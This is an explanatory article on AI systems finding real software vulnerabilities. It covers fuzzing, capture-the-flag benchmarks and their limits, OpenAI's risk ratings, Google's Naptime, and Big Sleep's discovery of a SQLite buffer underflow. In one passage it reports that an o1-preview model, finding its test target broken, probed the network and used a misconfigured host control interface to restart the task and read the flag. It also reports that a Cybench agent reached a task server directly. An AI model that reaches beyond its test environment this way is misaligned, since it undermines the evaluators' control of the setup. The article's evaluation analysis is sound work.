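# Previously unknown vulnerabilities found by AI systems in widely used software

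## Vulnerabilities, fuzzing and capture-the-flag tests

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break a security boundary, for example to read another user's files or take control of a machine over the network. For decades, human specialists and automated testing tools found nearly all such flaws. Since late 2024, AI systems have found some too, including previously unreported flaws in widely used software such as the SQLite database engine, the OpenSSL encryption library and the Linux kernel. Most of these systems are built around large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code and can write both.

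These discoveries also bear on how to measure the hacking ability of AI models. Researchers had often used security puzzles, but it is unclear how well a poor score on puzzles predicts poor performance on real code.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A program that prints the wrong date has a bug, but an attacker gains nothing from it. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This generally includes insecure default settings, but not dangers that an authorised user creates by changing a well-documented setting.

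The same rules determine how vulnerabilities are counted. If an arithmetic error causes a program to write to the wrong place in memory, the error and the bad write count as one vulnerability. If ten products contain the same faulty code, they share one entry. The number of vulnerabilities is therefore roughly the number of separate repairs needed, and it can be much smaller than the number of products at risk.

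A previously unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, is one that the software's developers did not know of when somebody found it. Once public, it usually has a CVE number, such as CVE-2024-9143, in which a year is followed by a sequence number of four or more digits. Organisations authorised by the CVE program assign these numbers, and the one closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to do so. The assigning organisation needs reasonable evidence that the flaw exists, so a CVE number is decent evidence that a flaw is real, but little evidence of how dangerous it is. A flaw without a number may still be real, because the rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available.

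A separate scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how severe a vulnerability is from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score below 4 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score reflects only the flaw's innate characteristics, not whether attackers are using it or how much a given organisation depends on the software. When a vulnerability is published with no details at all, the database's policy is to assume the worst and rate it 10.0.

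Until April 2026, NIST aimed to add its own score to every entry in the database. It stopped because of the volume of submissions, which NIST (2026) reported had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST now prioritises the entries it considers most critical, and no longer routinely adds a score where the organisation that assigned the entry's number has already given one. A recently found vulnerability may therefore have only a rating from the software's own maker, or no rating at all.

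People who find a software flaw usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the vendor or, in an open-source project, to the maintainers, who look after the project and accept fixes to it. The flaw is then kept under embargo while the vendor or maintainers prepare a fix, and the two sides try to agree on a publication date. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such disclosures, the aim is to reduce attackers' advantage while the flaw is being fixed.

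Vendors and finders disagree about how long the embargo should last. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure" because vendors think it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders think it irresponsible to leave a flaw unpatched for long. The embargo also makes AI finds harder to judge, because they enter the public record late, sometimes by months, and outsiders cannot check claims about flaws that are still secret.

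### Three memory flaws

Three kinds of flaw recur among the vulnerabilities AI systems have found. All three are memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Languages such as Java manage memory automatically and largely prevent these flaws. C and C++ leave much of this work to the programmer, and SQLite, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel are all written mainly in C.

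A write outside a buffer happens when a program stores data beyond the memory set aside for it, such as an eleventh item in a space meant for ten. The extra item can overwrite data that another part of the program uses. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the range of results. The program may crash or continue with corrupted data. In some cases, an attacker who controls what is written can make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

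If the clerk instead works backwards from number 19 and fails to stop at 10, her next letter goes into number 9, which also belongs to somebody else. This is a buffer underflow, in which the program writes before the start of the buffer. MITRE's *CWE-124* lists it as a kind of out-of-bounds write and gives a negative position number as one typical cause. "Underwrite" and "underrun" refer to the same flaw, and some people also use "underflow" for reading before the start of a buffer.

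A use-after-free occurs when one piece of code releases a stretch of memory but goes on using the old address. If the system has since given that memory to another piece of code, the first can read or overwrite the second's data. MITRE's *CWE-416* treats this flaw as the result of an earlier mistake, such as confusion over which part of the program is responsible for releasing the memory, or bad timing between two parts that run at once. The cause and the damage can be far apart in the code, so someone reading one function at a time could easily see nothing wrong.

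### How fuzzing works

The main automated way to catch such flaws is fuzzing, which means feeding a program a very large number of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. The term comes from Barton Miller, who around 1990 noticed Unix programs crashing when he sent them remote commands during a thunderstorm. According to *Fuzz testing*, part of the documentation for Google's Fuchsia operating system, he and his students went on to find inputs that crashed more than a quarter of the common Unix utilities they examined.

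Miller's inputs were random. Google now prefers coverage-guided fuzzing, which tracks what each input makes the program do. To test a library that decodes images, for example, a developer first writes a fuzz target (also called a harness), which is a small program that accepts a string of bytes and passes it to the library as if it were an image file. The fuzzer can reach the library only through this harness. The developer then compiles the library with extra instructions, some of which record which blocks of code run, while others, known as sanitizers, check for memory corruption that might otherwise go unnoticed.

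The fuzzer then starts a loop by taking a sample file from its collection, the corpus, and altering it slightly, perhaps by changing a few bytes or cutting a piece out. It runs the target on the altered file. If the file makes the library execute code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and bases further variants on it. If something fails, the loop ends and the fuzzer typically saves a reproducer, an input that lets developers trigger the same fault again. Otherwise, it picks another file and continues, for up to days or years.

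The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, one of the standard fuzzers, describes the method as evolutionary. A random string of bytes would almost never pass an image library's first check for a valid header. But if a variant happens to pass, the fuzzer keeps it in the corpus and mutates it to produce new variants, which may pass the second check, and so on.

After a fuzzer crashes a program, somebody has to check the report to decide whether the bug is real, new and serious. This is called triage. Google's ClusterFuzz, a system for running fuzzers at scale, treats buffer overflows and uses of freed memory as possible security vulnerabilities, and puts timeouts and exhausted memory in a different class. Triage also includes tracing the cause, because a sanitizer reports when a memory error occurs but not the mistake that led to it.

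According to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), OSS-Fuzz, the company's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years. But GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* notes that serious flaws persist even in mature projects that have been in the service for years.

Part of the explanation is that a fuzzer tests only the code its fuzz targets reach. If the image library's only target calls the routine for opening files, the fuzzer will never run the routine for saving them, however long it runs. Even when a target reaches the right function, the faulty branch may need a combination of values that small random changes are very unlikely to produce. Coverage data doesn't reveal this gap, because it shows that a line ran but not whether it ran with the value that triggers the bug.

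More fuzz targets would help, but they take work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* divides the job into five steps. A developer drafts the target, gets it to compile, runs it and fixes obvious mistakes, runs it for longer and traces any crashes to their cause, and finally fixes the vulnerabilities. Google has written that two flaws might have stayed undiscovered indefinitely without code written entirely by a language model.

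### Capture-the-flag tasks

Fuzzing tests software, while capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks test the person or model attacking it. A CTF task is a security puzzle, built to be solvable, in which the solver tries to recover a hidden string called the "flag". The puzzle may be a small website with an insecure login page, a badly designed cipher, or a program with a planted memory flaw. Security students and professionals have long competed on such tasks.

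Capture-the-flag puzzles suit the testing of AI models because marking them takes no judgement, only a check that the model produced the right string. The tester puts the model in an isolated computer system with a scaffold (the tools, prompts and control code that let it act on a task) and gives it a suite of puzzles. A model that solves 10 out of 40 scores 25%. The score depends on more than the model. It is higher if the suite has more easy puzzles or if the tester allows ten attempts at each puzzle and counts any success, and better tools can also raise it.

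Capture-the-flag puzzles are easier than real software in some ways and harder in others. A puzzle's author guarantees that there is a flaw to find and usually keeps the program small, while real code may run to millions of lines with no guarantee of a flaw. But capturing a flag usually requires an attack that works from start to finish, whereas someone can report a real flaw without building an exploit, a working demonstration that the flaw breaks a security boundary.

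People often consider only the first difference when they interpret CTF scores, and treat a score as the upper limit of a model's real ability. By this interpretation, a model that fails contrived puzzles cannot find flaws in real software.

### Five questions to put to every find

A reported find is evidence against that inference only if the flaw was real and the AI did a substantial part of the work of finding it. Announcements vary a lot in how much detail they include on these two points, so both are worth checking each time.

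1. Was the flaw new? The developers may already have had a report of it, or a fix in preparation. A model may also have met a description of the flaw in its training data, in which case it has remembered something rather than found it.

2. Was the affected code in use? A flaw in a development version, or in a feature that few people switch on, endangers fewer users than one in a standard release. It may be every bit as hard to find, though, so the answer affects the practical importance of a find more than its value as evidence of ability.

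3. How serious was it? A score helps, provided one knows who gave it. An exploit is stronger evidence than a crash, since plenty of crashes lead nowhere.

4. What did the AI do, and what did people or other tools do? A person may have picked the project, the file, even the kind of flaw to look for. In variant analysis, the search for flaws similar to one already found and fixed, the model starts with a substantial hint. With fuzzing, a model may write the target while an ordinary fuzzer produces the crash. Checking may be a separate job again: OpenSSF (2026), the Open Source Security Foundation, advises developers to have one step propose flaws and another confirm them, because an AI agent that attempts both at once often talks itself out of real ones.

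5. How many attempts and false reports lay behind it? The same OpenSSF guidance warns that a single run will probably miss things that later runs would catch, so one success may stand on top of many failures. False positives, reports of vulnerabilities that turn out not to be vulnerabilities, cost maintainers time whether or not a real flaw sits among them. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) recalls that the early flood from AI tools was predominantly "AI slop". A system that sends in one real flaw along with three mistaken reports is useful to a small project. If it sends three hundred, the maintainers may never get as far as the real one.

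## What capture-the-flag scores suggested in 2024

Before AI systems began reporting real flaws in late 2024, much of the public evidence about their hacking ability came from puzzles and small test programs, and most scores were low. The best model in a Stanford University test solved 7 of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI drew on similar results when it rated its models' cybersecurity risk as low. But two Google researchers had already raised one model's score on a test from close to zero to perfect by changing only the set-up around it.

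### Cybench

The Stanford test, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), collected 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Sixteen were about cryptography and eight about web security. Only two came from the category competitors call "pwn", where the solver takes control of a running program or system, often through a memory flaw. Cybench therefore did little to test directly for the kind of flaw that AI systems later found in SQLite, OpenSSL and Linux.

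In one of the easier tasks, the solver receives the source code of a website with a login page. The code exposes a username and password, and a mistake in how the site checks one-time passcodes lets a visitor bypass the check. The solver has to notice both problems and combine them to get the flag.

Competition organisers usually grade a task's difficulty by their own judgement. Zhang and colleagues instead used its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it during the competition. Teams have good reason to hurry because they compete for extra points or prizes for solving a task first. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

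This measure is imprecise. For two of the four competitions, the researchers counted from the start of the event, so a task's time may include hours the team spent on other tasks. For two tasks, they had to estimate the time from announcements on a chat server. The measure can also understate how difficult a task is for most people. Thousands of teams entered the largest competition, and a task that took the fastest of them 11 minutes might take an ordinary professional much longer.

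Zhang and colleagues ran eight models in the same scaffold. In each round, the model wrote its reasoning and one command, and the scaffold ran the command and returned the output. Each model had one attempt per task and at most 15 rounds, and it could see only the original instructions and the last three rounds. It could read up to 6,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, and most models could write no more than 2,000.

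Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 7 tasks solved (17.5%). OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 5, and Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 4 each. Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved 3 (7.5%), and Llama 3 70B came last with 2. Only four tasks separated Gemini from the leader, so a little luck could have changed the ranking.

More strikingly, no model working without help solved a task that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks that the fastest humans had solved within 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken them about 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues thought the models lacked the insights that take experts time to work out.

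The researchers also split each task into a series of questions, such as which file contains the flaw, with the flag as the last answer. On average, o1-preview answered 46.8% of these questions correctly, but it recovered the flag in only 10% of tasks. Naming the faulty file is closer to finding a vulnerability than recovering a flag is, so the flag scores missed some of the model's relevant ability. However, the questions also gave the model hints that it would not have with real software.

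Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11.7% of the questions correctly, mostly because it submitted answers to just 22% of them. It got just over half of those right, not far below GPT-4o's 58%. It may have answered only the easy ones. But it had five rounds per question, and its total score counts running out of rounds the same as a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scaffold was limiting the models' scores. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts per task in each of four scaffolds and counted the best result. With a live terminal session, Claude's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. GPT-4o often left out the character that works like the Enter key, so its commands didn't run. In one attempt, it took eight more rounds to correct this, then made the same mistake again.

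Neither model, unaided, solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, whichever of the four scaffolds it used. This is decent evidence that the cut-off wasn't just a result of one set-up, though all four scaffolds had the same limits on rounds and text. With both the live terminal and the guiding questions, however, Claude solved a task that had taken the fastest human team over two hours.

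### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on testing and risks, with each major model. In 2024 its policy, the Preparedness Framework, was to rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including cybersecurity. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating was medium or below with safeguards in place. Capture-the-flag results were the main evidence that OpenAI published for the cybersecurity rating, so they had some influence on release decisions.

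OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published in August 2024, reports tests of the model on 172 capture-the-flag tasks at high school, collegiate and professional levels. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each task and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It often began with a reasonable strategy but failed to switch when that strategy didn't work. It sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window.

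For its *o1 System Card*, published in September 2024, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts and up to 60 rounds. An in-house expert chose tasks that required at least two linked steps and that a model couldn't solve by copying a textbook example. OpenAI waived these requirements for the high-school tasks and left those tasks out of its risk evaluations, so the higher scores in the first column below did not count towards the o1 models' rating.

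| Model | System card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final version | September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version | September 2024 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, new method | December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |

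OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk of all these models as low.

In the first two cards, the models solved some professional tasks but no collegiate ones, which seems odd. OpenAI explained in the September card that its professional set was much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions from o1-preview and o1-mini were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. For example, the organisers had designed one task around an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough to solve it.

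Between September and December, o1-preview's collegiate score rose from 0% to 25%. OpenAI called the differences between the two sets of results slight and attributed them to an "updated evaluation methodology". The September score was therefore not a limit on what o1-preview could do, and other early scores of 0% may not have been limits either.

The December scores may not come from the released version of o1. thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes a post by an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who wrote that the company ran these evaluations on an earlier version that was worse at following instructions. The SQLite and OpenSSL finds were also public by December, so only the August and September system cards record what OpenAI had concluded before those finds were public.

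One episode in the September card didn't fit the scoring, because the model got the flag without attacking the target program. OpenAI was testing a version of o1-preview without the full safety training, and a bug stopped the target program from starting. The model looked around the network and found a control interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake on the machine running the test. It used this to start a fresh copy of the task and read the flag. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and wrote that it did not rely on that part of the system for security.

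Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with Cybench, where an agent got directly into the task's server before they isolated it. These were simple configuration mistakes, far easier to find than a memory flaw in mature software. Still, nobody had planted them, and both agents found them in real systems after the test designers had missed them.

The low ratings didn't last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability.

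### How firmly people drew the conclusion

The people running these tests stated their conclusions with different degrees of confidence, and those conclusions were narrower than a claim that language models could never find a real vulnerability.

Researchers at Meta tested models on small faulty programs for *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) and concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". This conclusion applied only to the models of the day, but it was still a prediction about real attacks based on artificial tests.

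Zhang and colleagues also thought their results carried over to some extent, arguing that carefully chosen capture-the-flag tasks "can serve as effective proxies for real-world hacking". They explained their decision to release their code by writing that current agents couldn't complete difficult tasks, "which limits the risk they pose". In a shorter summary, they gave as one reason that their testing "did not reveal significant risks". But they also warned in the paper that AI agents might soon substantially outclass other automated tools.

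OpenAI's conclusion was the most formal because it included a risk rating. In September it judged that neither o1-preview nor o1-mini "sufficiently advance real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities" to reach medium risk. That judgment was about exploiting vulnerabilities, not finding them. OpenAI's tests couldn't separate the two skills, because a model that found the flaw in a task but failed to build a working attack scored zero, the same as a model that found nothing.

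METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tried o1-preview and o1-mini on multi-step tasks before their release. According to the September card, METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do, partly because small changes to the scaffold had improved results a lot. It thought only a small proportion of the o1-preview agents' failures reflected fundamental limitations of the model. METR was testing the ability to act independently, mostly on tasks that didn't involve hacking, but the same doubt applies to capture-the-flag scores.

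In December, OpenAI itself wrote that its evaluations "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks". A model can do at least what it did in the test, but a low rating also assumes that it can't do much more. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument for a ceiling.

### Project Naptime

Google published good evidence against that assumption in June 2024, two months before the GPT-4o card and Cybench. Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities in widely used software, had been building a scaffold for language models called Naptime since mid-2023. Two members of the team, Glazunov and Brand (2024), tried it on two groups of tests from Meta's CyberSecEval 2.

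Both groups used small, artificially generated programs with memory flaws, so a model could not have memorised the answers. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model had to supply an input that made the program print a score it could not reach in normal use. In the tests Meta called "advanced memory corruption", the input had to crash the program. Full success scored 1, and partial success scored less.

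Meta's set-up was harsh. The model received the whole source file and had to reply with nothing but the input. It could not write out its reasoning or run the program to see what happened. Glazunov and Brand thought this was unrealistically difficult, since a human expert works by forming a guess, testing it, and revising it. Naptime let the model write out its reasoning and gave it four tools:

- A code browser showed the source of a function or variable and the places where the program used it.
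- A Python tool ran small scripts, which is useful for exact arithmetic and for producing inputs with precise contents.
- A debugger ran the program on a chosen input and could pause it so that the model could look at the values inside.
- A reporter let the model declare success or give up. If it declared success, a separate part of Naptime checked whether the program really had crashed or met the test's other condition.

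Each attempt could have up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several different ideas within one attempt, but found this very inefficient. They got better results by running many separate attempts and keeping any that passed the automatic check.

The table compares Meta's single-reply format with Naptime. In the memory-corruption rows, both formats use AddressSanitizer, a sanitizer that catches hidden memory errors, and Glazunov and Brand had removed an unintended easy solution.

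| Test | Model | One reply | Best of 20 replies | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
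| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Glazunov and Brand advertised an improvement of up to 20 times, from the 0.05 that Meta had reported for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows to 1.00. This compares a single reply with the best of several attempts, which flatters Naptime somewhat. But extra tries alone explain little of the gain. Twenty replies in Meta's format brought GPT-4 Turbo only to 0.20, and every success among them was partial. A single Naptime attempt brought it to 0.71. (An attempt of 16 steps also uses more computing power than one short reply, so the comparison still isn't perfectly even.)

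The memory-corruption result was much weaker than the headline suggested. Glazunov and Brand reported a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, although their table gives Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo as 0.16. Some of the rise came from better detection. When they added AddressSanitizer, GPT-4 Turbo's single-reply score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 because memory errors that had gone unnoticed now counted. They then noticed that many of the programs had an internal check that a model could easily trip to cause a crash. Without that check, Naptime's best score for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On a single attempt, Naptime barely raised GPT-4 Turbo's score and slightly lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Its advantage appeared over many attempts, while the models in Meta's format soon stopped improving.

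Even with these deductions, the buffer-overflow result is hard to dismiss. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 on the same test programs when only the set-up changed, so the first score could not have measured the model alone. It measured how well GPT-4 Turbo did when it had to answer at once, without working anything out or checking the result.

A scaffold can't make up for a weak model, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, gained almost nothing from Naptime on the buffer-overflow tests. Glazunov and Brand thought the tools were of little use to a model that couldn't link several tool calls together. Instructions also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored only 0.26 with Naptime after 20 attempts, but up to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

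A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. A model that solves a task fairly can do it in at least one set-up, but a failure may mean either that the model is too weak or that the tester gave it the wrong tools, too few rounds or unclear instructions. A low score is good evidence of the limit of a model's ability only if the tester has tried hard to find a better set-up and failed. Zhang and colleagues tried four scaffolds, and OpenAI wrote that it had tried custom training and scaffolding where relevant, but the jump in o1-preview's collegiate score suggests that there was still room for improvement.

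Glazunov and Brand thought that "substantial progress is still needed before these tools can have a meaningful impact" on researchers' daily work. Each of their test programs contained a bug, and the model never had to work out how to send the program input. In a large real program, much of the work is deciding where to look and what an attacker could control, and neither Naptime's scores nor Cybench's measured that. Google later developed Naptime into a system called Big Sleep. According to the programmer Willison (2024), it was based around Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that had solved 3 of Cybench's 40 tasks.

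## November 2024: Google's Big Sleep finds a flaw in SQLite

On 1 November 2024, Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine that developers build into their own programs. ITPro describes SQLite as the most widely deployed open-source database engine. Project Zero developed Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The run that found the flaw used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

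Google Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable, previously unknown memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Those qualifications were necessary because another AI system had found a different flaw in SQLite in August. That discovery led Big Sleep's developers to choose SQLite as their target.

### Team Atlanta's find in August

The other system, Atlantis, competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated tools that find and fix vulnerabilities. *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* (Wheeler, 2024) lists the five open-source projects used in the semifinal, including SQLite and the Linux kernel. The organisers had planted artificial flaws in them for the competing systems to find. Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final.

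Atlantis also found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted. According to Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the team didn't know beforehand that SQLite would be in the contest, and the discovery earned no points because only planted flaws counted.

The flaw was in SQLite's full-text search module. Some settings there consist of a name followed by a value, but one function never checked that the value was present. If a user left it out, the function read a zero from one place past the end of the list and used it as a memory address, an error called a null-pointer dereference, which crashed the program.

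Atlantis wrote, built and tested its own fix in about 15 minutes. SQLite's maintainers made a different fix on 6 August. SQLite (2024) lists that fix among the changes in version 3.46.1, a patch release of 13 August, so the flaw had been in released software.

Team Atlanta conceded that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. In IT Brew's *Google’s ‘Big Sleep’ AI agent finds a zero day* (2024), Mark Brand of Project Zero explained that such a flaw can crash a program but doesn't usually let an attacker take control of it. His team wanted to see whether its own tool could find something more serious.

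Atlantis combined language models with conventional program analysis, and Team Atlanta did not say how much each contributed to finding the flaw. Project Zero published extracts from Big Sleep's successful run, so it is easier to tell what the model did.

### Why the team searched for variants

Big Sleep's developers had the agent look for flaws similar to one already fixed, a task called variant analysis, rather than search all of SQLite for any kind of flaw. Variant analysis had also been a particular focus of Naptime.

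The developers had two reasons for starting from past bugs. Attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, so fuzzing evidently wasn't catching these variants, and attackers could find them by hand with reasonable effort. The developers also thought this task suited the language models of the time better than open-ended research, since a past bug provides a specific theory to test, that there is probably a similar bug somewhere else.

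Until then, they had measured the agent's progress on small programs with known vulnerabilities. SQLite was their first extensive trial on real code. They collected recent commits (recorded changes to source code) and removed by hand those that were trivial or affected only the documentation. They gave the agent a commit's message and its diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and asked it to look through the current version of SQLite for related problems that might remain unfixed.

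The agent had Naptime's code browser and debugger, so it could read any part of SQLite's source and run the program on its own inputs.

The successful run started from a commit that Project Zero called "a fairly large and non-obvious change" and the agent summarized as an improvement to how SQLite planned certain queries. SC Media's *Google’s Big Sleep LLM agent discovers exploitable bug in SQLite* instead describes the starting point as an earlier SQLite vulnerability. The link between the commit and the flaw was looser than the term "variant analysis" suggests. The commit indicated roughly which part of SQLite to examine, but it did not contain an example of the flaw to look for.

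### A column number of −1

The flaw was in the code for generate_series, a feature that produces a list of whole numbers. For example, a request for the numbers from 1 to 10 in steps of 3 returns 1, 4, 7 and 10. SQLite treats this list as a table, although the table doesn't exist on disk. According to SQLite's documentation, the table has a visible column called "value" and hidden columns called "start", "stop" and "step". Each row also has an identifier, the rowid.

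Before SQLite runs a query, it works out how to use the query's conditions to avoid unnecessary work. For example, if a query asks only for values below 100, SQLite doesn't need to generate higher ones. For generate_series, the function seriesBestIndex handles this step. It goes through the conditions one at a time and records those on start, stop or step in an array with seven slots.

The function chooses the slot by subtracting 1 from the column's number. The notes for start, stop and step, which are columns 1, 2 and 3, go in slots 0, 1 and 2. But SQLite gives the row identifier, which isn't an ordinary column, the number −1. Subtracting 1 gives −2, so the function writes its note two places before the array begins, which is a buffer underflow.

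In Project Zero's tests, the misplaced note overwrote half of a memory address the function was about to use to find the next condition. What it overwrites depends on how the developer compiles SQLite. Project Zero judged the result likely exploitable.

The mistake was less than seven weeks old when SQLite fixed it. The function had previously skipped every condition on a column numbered below 1, which covered both the value column (number 0) and the row identifier (number −1). On 22 August 2024, a developer changed the function to use conditions on the value column. The change, recorded in SQLite's *Check-in [d50b784807]* (2024), replaced the test for "less than 1" with a test for "equal to 0", so the function no longer skipped conditions on the row identifier.

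The repair on 9 October was also small. In SQLite's *Check-in [41d58a01]* (2024), the developer put the old test back and placed the new code inside it, so the function again ignores conditions on the row identifier.

The function also contained an assertion, a line that stops the program if something the programmer assumed is false. This one required the slot number to be between 0 and 2. Developers normally turn assertions on for testing and leave them out of the released program, where the bad write would go ahead without any immediate sign. Big Sleep's developers gave the agent a version with assertions on, so a query with the wrong kind of condition would stop the program at once and the agent would know which line had failed.

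### From a wrong guess to a crash

The agent began by summarising the commit, which changed how SQLite handles conditions shared between the two sides of an "or". It guessed that the change might have left a mistake in two of the planning functions involved, neither of which was seriesBestIndex.

After reading more of the code, the agent tried to check the guess by adapting a test that the commit's author had included. The test failed only because it depended on a module for the scripting language Tcl that the agent's copy of SQLite didn't include.

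The agent worked out from the error message that it needed a different virtual table, SQLite's term for a table that code produces on demand. It searched the source code for built-in ones, found several, and started with generate_series. A few steps later, it had a query that reached one of the functions it suspected. That function called seriesBestIndex, the assertion failed, and the program crashed.

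So the agent found the flaw while looking for a different one. Before the crash, it could describe its target only as "incorrect constraint handling" ("constraint" is SQLite's term for a condition). Project Zero considered this description vague, but thought the run was a little like the work of a human researcher, who may also start with one idea, consider others and end up reproducing a slightly different bug.

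After the program crashed, the agent's explanation became much more precise. It identified the column number as the cause, noted that the row identifier uses −1, and wrote a new query to trigger the failure. It swapped the numbers for stop and step, but this did not affect the result. Project Zero thought the agent's final summary was almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

The run is good evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro could explore a large program, recover from a failed test and explain a crash. It is weaker evidence that the model could spot a vulnerability by reading code, since it recognised this one only after an assertion had pointed to the line. Without assertions, an agent with the same tools might have missed the flaw unless the bad write itself caused a crash or a sanitizer caught it.

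The model's existing knowledge also helped. In other runs, Project Zero saw it use generate_series without first checking which tables were available, and remarked that it seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than the team did. SQLite is well known, and its code and documentation are public. A model would presumably know less about an obscure program.

### Why fuzzing had missed the flaw

The query that exposed the flaw was short and simple, so Project Zero asked why years of fuzzing hadn't found it. The reason was mainly the harnesses, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The harness that Google's OSS-Fuzz service used for SQLite didn't include generate_series. Another harness contained a copy of seriesBestIndex from before the mistake was introduced. A third set-up covered the command-line program that Big Sleep tested, but few people seemed to use that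 set-up.

SQLite had been fuzzed extensively, but the faulty version of this function was a few weeks old and the main fuzzing service never ran it. It would therefore be misleading to say that the flaw had survived years of fuzzing.

Project Zero then tried to find the flaw with AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer. The team followed SQLite's own instructions, targeted the command-line program, and checked that the starting inputs contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid". After 150 CPU-hours, or just over six days on one processor core, AFL had not found the flaw.

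The team made the task easier, for instance by adding the necessary keywords to the list of SQL words AFL could insert into its inputs. Even so, AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only if its collection of inputs already included one very close to the crashing query.

AFL had difficulty finding the flaw partly because measuring coverage gave it little help. An ordinary condition on the stop column and a bad condition on the row identifier run through almost exactly the same lines of seriesBestIndex, differing only in the column number. A fuzzer that keeps inputs for reaching new code therefore gets no signal that it is getting closer to the flaw.

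AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, the language for database queries. Random changes to a query usually break its grammar, so SQLite rejects it before running the code worth testing. The agent avoided this problem because it could write valid SQL.

This makes AFL a fairly weak comparison. Project Zero acknowledged this, writing that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be "at least as effective" as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. SQLite's own history provides some support for this. Maik (2023), in *Assertion violation, Segmentation Fault, and Heap Buffer Overflow*, reported what appeared to be four separate faults in SQLite, two of them writes or reads beyond a buffer. Maik, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, found them while testing grammar-based fuzzers, which build inputs from a description of the input language so that most are valid.

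A fuzzer of this sort might well have combined generate_series with the row identifier if its grammar had included both. But somebody has to write the grammar, and can easily leave out a feature like generate_series, as happened with the OSS-Fuzz harness. Big Sleep had an advantage here because its developers didn't have to tell the agent about the feature. Project Zero did not publish how much computing power the agent used, so it is unclear which method needs less.

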